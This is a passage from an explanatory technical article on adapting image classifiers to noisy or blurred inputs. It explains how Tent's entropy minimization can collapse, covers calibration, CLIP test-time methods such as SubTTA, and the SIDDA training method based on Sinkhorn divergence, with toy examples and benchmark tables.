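2. The program calculates the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is 0 when one category has all of the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely.
3. The program works out how a small change in each scale and shift would alter the average entropy.
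4. It adjusts the scales and shifts to lower the entropy, and the next batch starts from the adjusted network.

The entropy involves no labels, so Tent has no direct way to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. With two categories, let $u$ be the score in favour of "cat" and $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ its probability. The entropy $H$ then changes with the score as

$$\frac{dH}{du} = -u\,p\,(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy moves a score further from zero, so for a single image Tent strengthens the network's existing prediction. A prediction can change only because all images share the same scales and shifts, so adjustments that lower the entropy for most of the batch can move other images across the decision boundary.

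The one-pixel sensor shows when this works. Suppose its score for "bright" rises by 1 with each photon above the threshold, and entropy minimization can change only the threshold. Predictions have the highest entropy when the count is near the threshold, so minimizing entropy moves the threshold towards counts that rarely occur.

When dim and bright objects average 20 and 60 photons, few counts fall between the two groups. Minimizing the average entropy moves a threshold that starts at 55 down into this gap, and the error falls from about 12 percent almost to the Bayes error of 0.05 percent. When the averages are 2 and 6 photons, the groups overlap. The average entropy is then 0.37 at the best threshold of 3.5, 0.30 at the clean-trained threshold of 5.5, and 0.25 at 6.5. Minimizing it therefore raises the threshold from 5.5, away from the best value, until the classifier labels every object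 dim and is wrong half of the time.

### Collapse and overconfidence

Real networks can collapse in a similar way. Small batches make collapse more likely because the statistics and each update depend on only a few images. Mixed corruptions cause trouble because images that need different corrections share a single set of statistics. In long streams, an early mistake can affect every later update, since each update starts from the result of the last one.

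Uneven category proportions are another cause. Park and colleagues studied networks whose training images came mostly from a few categories. Such a network is biased towards those categories, and entropy minimization increases the bias. On CIFAR-10-C, when the category proportions differed greatly between training and use, most of the adaptation methods they tested made the network less accurate, even though they had trained it with a method meant to offset the imbalance.

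Their remedy estimates the current category proportions from a running average of the network's predictions. A small auxiliary network, trained in advance on the labelled source images, adjusts the final layer to suit that estimate. If foxes become common at night, for example, the final layer should become more likely to predict "fox". Because the estimate comes from the predictions of the network being adapted, it could be inaccurate once that network has begun to collapse.

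Tent also damages calibration. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran it on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and found that the calibration error tripled between the start and the end of the stream. The noise stayed the same throughout, so the updates caused the increase. This may be because the network can lower the entropy, as Tent requires, just by becoming more confident. For example, doubling every score doesn't change which class scores highest, but it can raise a probability of 73 percent to 88 percent, which lowers the entropy.

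Nam and colleagues measure confidence differently. They randomly alter the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer's output and classify the image again. If 15 of 20 altered versions get the original answer, the initial confidence is 75 percent. A further factor lowers this figure when the network seems close to collapse. The method needs no gradients or labels, and in their tests its calibration error was on average 13 percentage points lower than that of conventional calibration. However, it adjusts only the confidence and does not correct wrong answers.

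Other safeguards protect the network itself. SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu and colleagues, 2023), skips images that would cause large, unreliable updates. RDumb (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals, which limits how long errors can build up.

### CLIP and other transformers

Vision transformers usually use layer normalization, which stores no statistics but has learned scales and shifts that can still be adapted. Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, compared 14 adaptation methods, including their own, SubTTA, on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five versions. "All" is the average over the 15 corruptions.

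| Method | ImageNet-C: shot noise | Defocus | All | CIFAR-10-C: shot noise | Defocus | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 12.5 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 71.7 | 61.2 |
| Tent | 5.7 | 25.3 | 25.2 | 18.3 | 81.4 | 61.9 |
| Mint | 20.4 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 58.7 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| BATCLIP | 21.0 | 25.9 | 30.1 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
| SubTTA | 22.9 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 66.6 | 81.5 | 76.3 |

Tent cut accuracy under shot noise by more than half on both benchmarks but raised it under defocus, and its average accuracy stayed almost unchanged. This pattern resembles the one-pixel sensor, where lowering the entropy helps when the classes are well separated and hurts when they overlap. However, Tent also raised accuracy under frosted-glass blur on ImageNet-C, where unadapted CLIP reached only 15.3 percent, so the pattern is not a strict rule.

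Tent was not the only method that lowered accuracy. On ImageNet-C, five of the 14 methods did so under shot noise and two did under defocus. The newer methods in the table all improved on unadapted CLIP under both corruptions, but none of the 14 raised accuracy under defocus by more than 3.6 points. The gain for ResNet-50 under Gaussian blur was also small. Gains were much larger on CIFAR-10-C, which has small images and milder noise.

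SubTTA starts from the embeddings of the category names. It finds the $r$ main directions in which these text embeddings vary, and the $r$ main directions of the image embeddings, which it updates with each batch. If $B_T$ and $B_V$ hold the two sets of directions, the program adapts the normalization layers to reduce

$$r - \|B_T B_V^{\top}\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sin^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets. Next it removes every part of an image embedding that lies outside the text directions, on the assumption that this part describes backgrounds, style or noise. Only then does it apply an objective such as entropy minimization. Zeng and colleagues found that these angles were smaller for correct answers than for wrong ones, and that they grew with the strength of the corruption. The improvement over Tent suggests that it helps to clean up the embeddings before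 trusting the network's own answers.

Some recent methods for CLIP avoid updating the network at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, keep one running average of image embeddings for each category. If CLIP gives category $j$ a probability $s_j$, a new embedding $F$ changes that category's average $P_j$ to

$$(1-\beta_j)P_j + \beta_j F, \qquad \beta_j = 1 - e^{-s_j/h},$$

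where $h$ controls the speed of the updates. The program compares later pictures with a blend of these averages and the text embeddings, then adds the result to CLIP's usual prediction.

This raised CLIP's average accuracy on ten datasets from 65.6 to 69.4 percent and kept 92 percent of its speed on ImageNet. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the text prompt for each picture, averaged 65.1 percent, slightly below unadapted CLIP. The datasets cover subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite scenes. None of them has added noise or blur, and more than a third of the average gain came from the satellite scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on dim or out-of-focus photos.

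### SIDDA

The other approach is to adapt during training. Pandya and colleagues' method, SIDDA, needs both labelled clean images and unlabelled degraded ones. It trains a network to give both kinds of image similar features in the last hidden layer, so that a final layer trained on the clean features should also work on the degraded ones.

Training begins with the clean images and their labels alone. After this warm-up, which took 30 epochs in one of the experiments, each step proceeds as follows:

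1. The program joins a batch of clean images and a batch of degraded ones and passes them through the network together, so that batch normalization applies the same statistics to both.
2. It calculates the usual classification loss $L_c$ from the clean images and their labels.
3. It calculates an alignment loss $L_a$, which measures how far apart the clean and degraded features lie.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

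The alignment loss is the Sinkhorn divergence, which comes from the theory of optimal transport. This theory treats each set of features as a pile of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of earth that goes from clean feature $z_i$ to degraded feature $z'_j$, and $d$ is the cost of moving it, the total cost is

$$\mathrm{OT}_\tau(s,t) = \min_\gamma \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d(z_i, z'_j) + \tau \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\ln\gamma_{ij}.$$

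The second term spreads the earth over more routes, which makes the plan faster to compute but distorts the cost, even between two identical sets. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

$$L_a = \mathrm{OT}_\tau(s,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\tau(s,s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\tau(t,t).$$

Suppose that a network has only one feature, with a value of 0 for clean cats and 4 for clean dogs, and that noise moves these values to 3 and 7. A classifier with its boundary at 2 labels the noisy cats as dogs, and matching each noisy picture to the nearest clean one makes the same mistake. Optimal transport instead compares plans for matching all the pictures at once, here by their average squared distance. Matching cats to cats and dogs to dogs gives an average of 9. Swapping them gives 1 for the noisy cats and 49 for the noisy dogs, an average of 25. The plan with the smaller average therefore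 matches the categories correctly, and training on it moves the noisy cats towards 0.

The two losses need a suitable balance, which developers often find by trial and error. SIDDA learns it instead, by minimizing

$$\frac{L_c}{2\eta_1^2} + \frac{L_a}{2\eta_2^2} + \ln|\eta_1\eta_2|.$$

For a fixed loss $L$, the best value of $\eta^2$ is $L$, so a smaller loss gets a larger weight. The logarithm stops the program from shrinking both weights to zero. Pandya and colleagues also require $\eta_2$ to be at least a quarter of $\eta_1$, which limits the alignment weight to 16 times the classification weight. SIDDA also sets $\tau$ automatically, to 5 percent of the largest distance between a clean and a degraded feature, with a minimum of 0.01.

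### Noisy digits, blurred digits and galaxies

The main tests used MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. A plain convolutional network reached 95.6 percent accuracy on clean images, 68.3 percent with Poisson noise and 75.0 percent with a Gaussian PSF of σ = 2 pixels. SIDDA raised accuracy to 76.2 percent on noisy images and 85.7 percent on blurred ones, recovering 29 percent of the accuracy lost to noise and 52 percent of that lost to blur. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of its original value. Because the added noise was equally strong in light and dark areas, the noise result may not carry over to a camera's shot noise, which grows with brightness.

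The gains were larger with symmetry-aware networks, which apply each filter in several rotated and mirrored orientations and combine the responses. The table gives accuracy on the noisy digits.

| Orientations per filter | Without SIDDA | With SIDDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain network) | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 75.4% |
| 4 | 67.9% | 85.0% |
| 8 | 70.3% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 71.7% | 89.0% |

SIDDA increased the lead of the network with eight orientations over the plain one from 2 points to 11, and on blurred digits the network with eight orientations reached 93.0 percent. Pandya and colleagues argue that symmetry limits the features a network can learn, which leaves fewer differences for the alignment to remove. The same network reached 97.3 percent on clean images, even though these symmetries seem a poor fit for digits, since half a turn makes a 6 look like a 9. The benefit of symmetry may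 be greater for galaxies, which have no natural upright position.

Experiments with the plain network on the noisy digits compared parts of the method with alternatives. Accuracy was 72.4 percent when both losses had equal fixed weights and 74.9 percent when alignment had ten times the weight. The learned weights did better than either, but their lead over the second is close to the variation between training runs, so their main advantage is that they remove the need to search for good fixed weights. Nearly exact optimal transport reached 75.5 percent but took 19 minutes to train instead of 8. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common alternative, reached only 68.9 percent. It depends heavily on one setting, which the researchers kept at a single value, so careful tuning might have improved the result.

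SIDDA also improved calibration on the degraded digits. For the plain network, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.41 to 0.36 under noise and from 0.38 to 0.27 under blur. For the network with eight orientations, it fell from 0.39 to 0.25 under noise and from 0.34 to 0.18 under blur. The plain network was wrong on 32 percent of the noisy digits, so overconfidence alone could give an ECE of at most 0.32, even with complete confidence in every answer. Part of the error must therefore come from correct answers with too little confidence, the opposite of the overconfidence that Tent produces.

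In a test on real telescope images, researchers trained networks on labelled galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and unlabelled galaxies from the newer DESI Imaging Surveys. Volunteers had classified the galaxies in both surveys, but the researchers used the DESI labels only to measure accuracy. SIDDA raised accuracy on the DESI images from 70.7 to 77.5 percent for the plain network and from 79.5 to 83.1 percent for the network with eight orientations.

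The two surveys differ in noise, PSF, pixel size, colour filters, and the brightness and distance of the galaxies, so the gain cannot be credited to noise and blur alone. The labelled images were also the older, lower-quality set, so the test adapted a model from degraded images to cleaner ones, the reverse of adapting a model trained on clean images to degraded ones.

### Aligned features, mismatched classes

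The Sinkhorn divergence does not use labels for the degraded images, so a low value does not show that the categories match. In the example with one feature, suppose the degradation instead moved the dogs to 3 and the cats to 7. The optimal plan would still have an objective value of 9, but it would match dogs with cats. Training could then reduce the divergence to zero while the classifier mislabels every degraded image.

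Alignment can also fail when the proportions of the categories differ. Suppose half of the clean pictures show cats and half show dogs, but 80 percent of the degraded ones show cats. The two sets of features can then match only if 30 percent of the degraded pictures show cats but have the features of dogs. The digit tests avoided this problem because they used balanced sets of images.

Pandya and colleagues cite a theoretical result in support of alignment,

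$$L_t \ge L_s - \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}},$$

where $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the classification losses on source and target and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between the two sets of features. But this inequality sets only a minimum for the target loss. When the features coincide, it says that the target loss is at least as large as the source loss, and it does not rule out a much larger one.

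Alignment can achieve little when the classes are poorly separated, as the hardest test of SIDDA shows. In this test, networks trained on labelled optical images of landscapes were adapted to unlabelled radar images of the same kinds of landscape. SIDDA brought the two sets of features closer together, but the categories still overlapped. The plain network's accuracy on radar images rose only from 31.3 to 36.8 percent, while its accuracy on optical images fell from 76.1 to 71.3 percent and its calibration got worse on both. Radar differs from optical images far more than a noisy photograph differs from a clean one, but in both cases the adapted network's accuracy can be checked on a small labelled sample from the target sensor.
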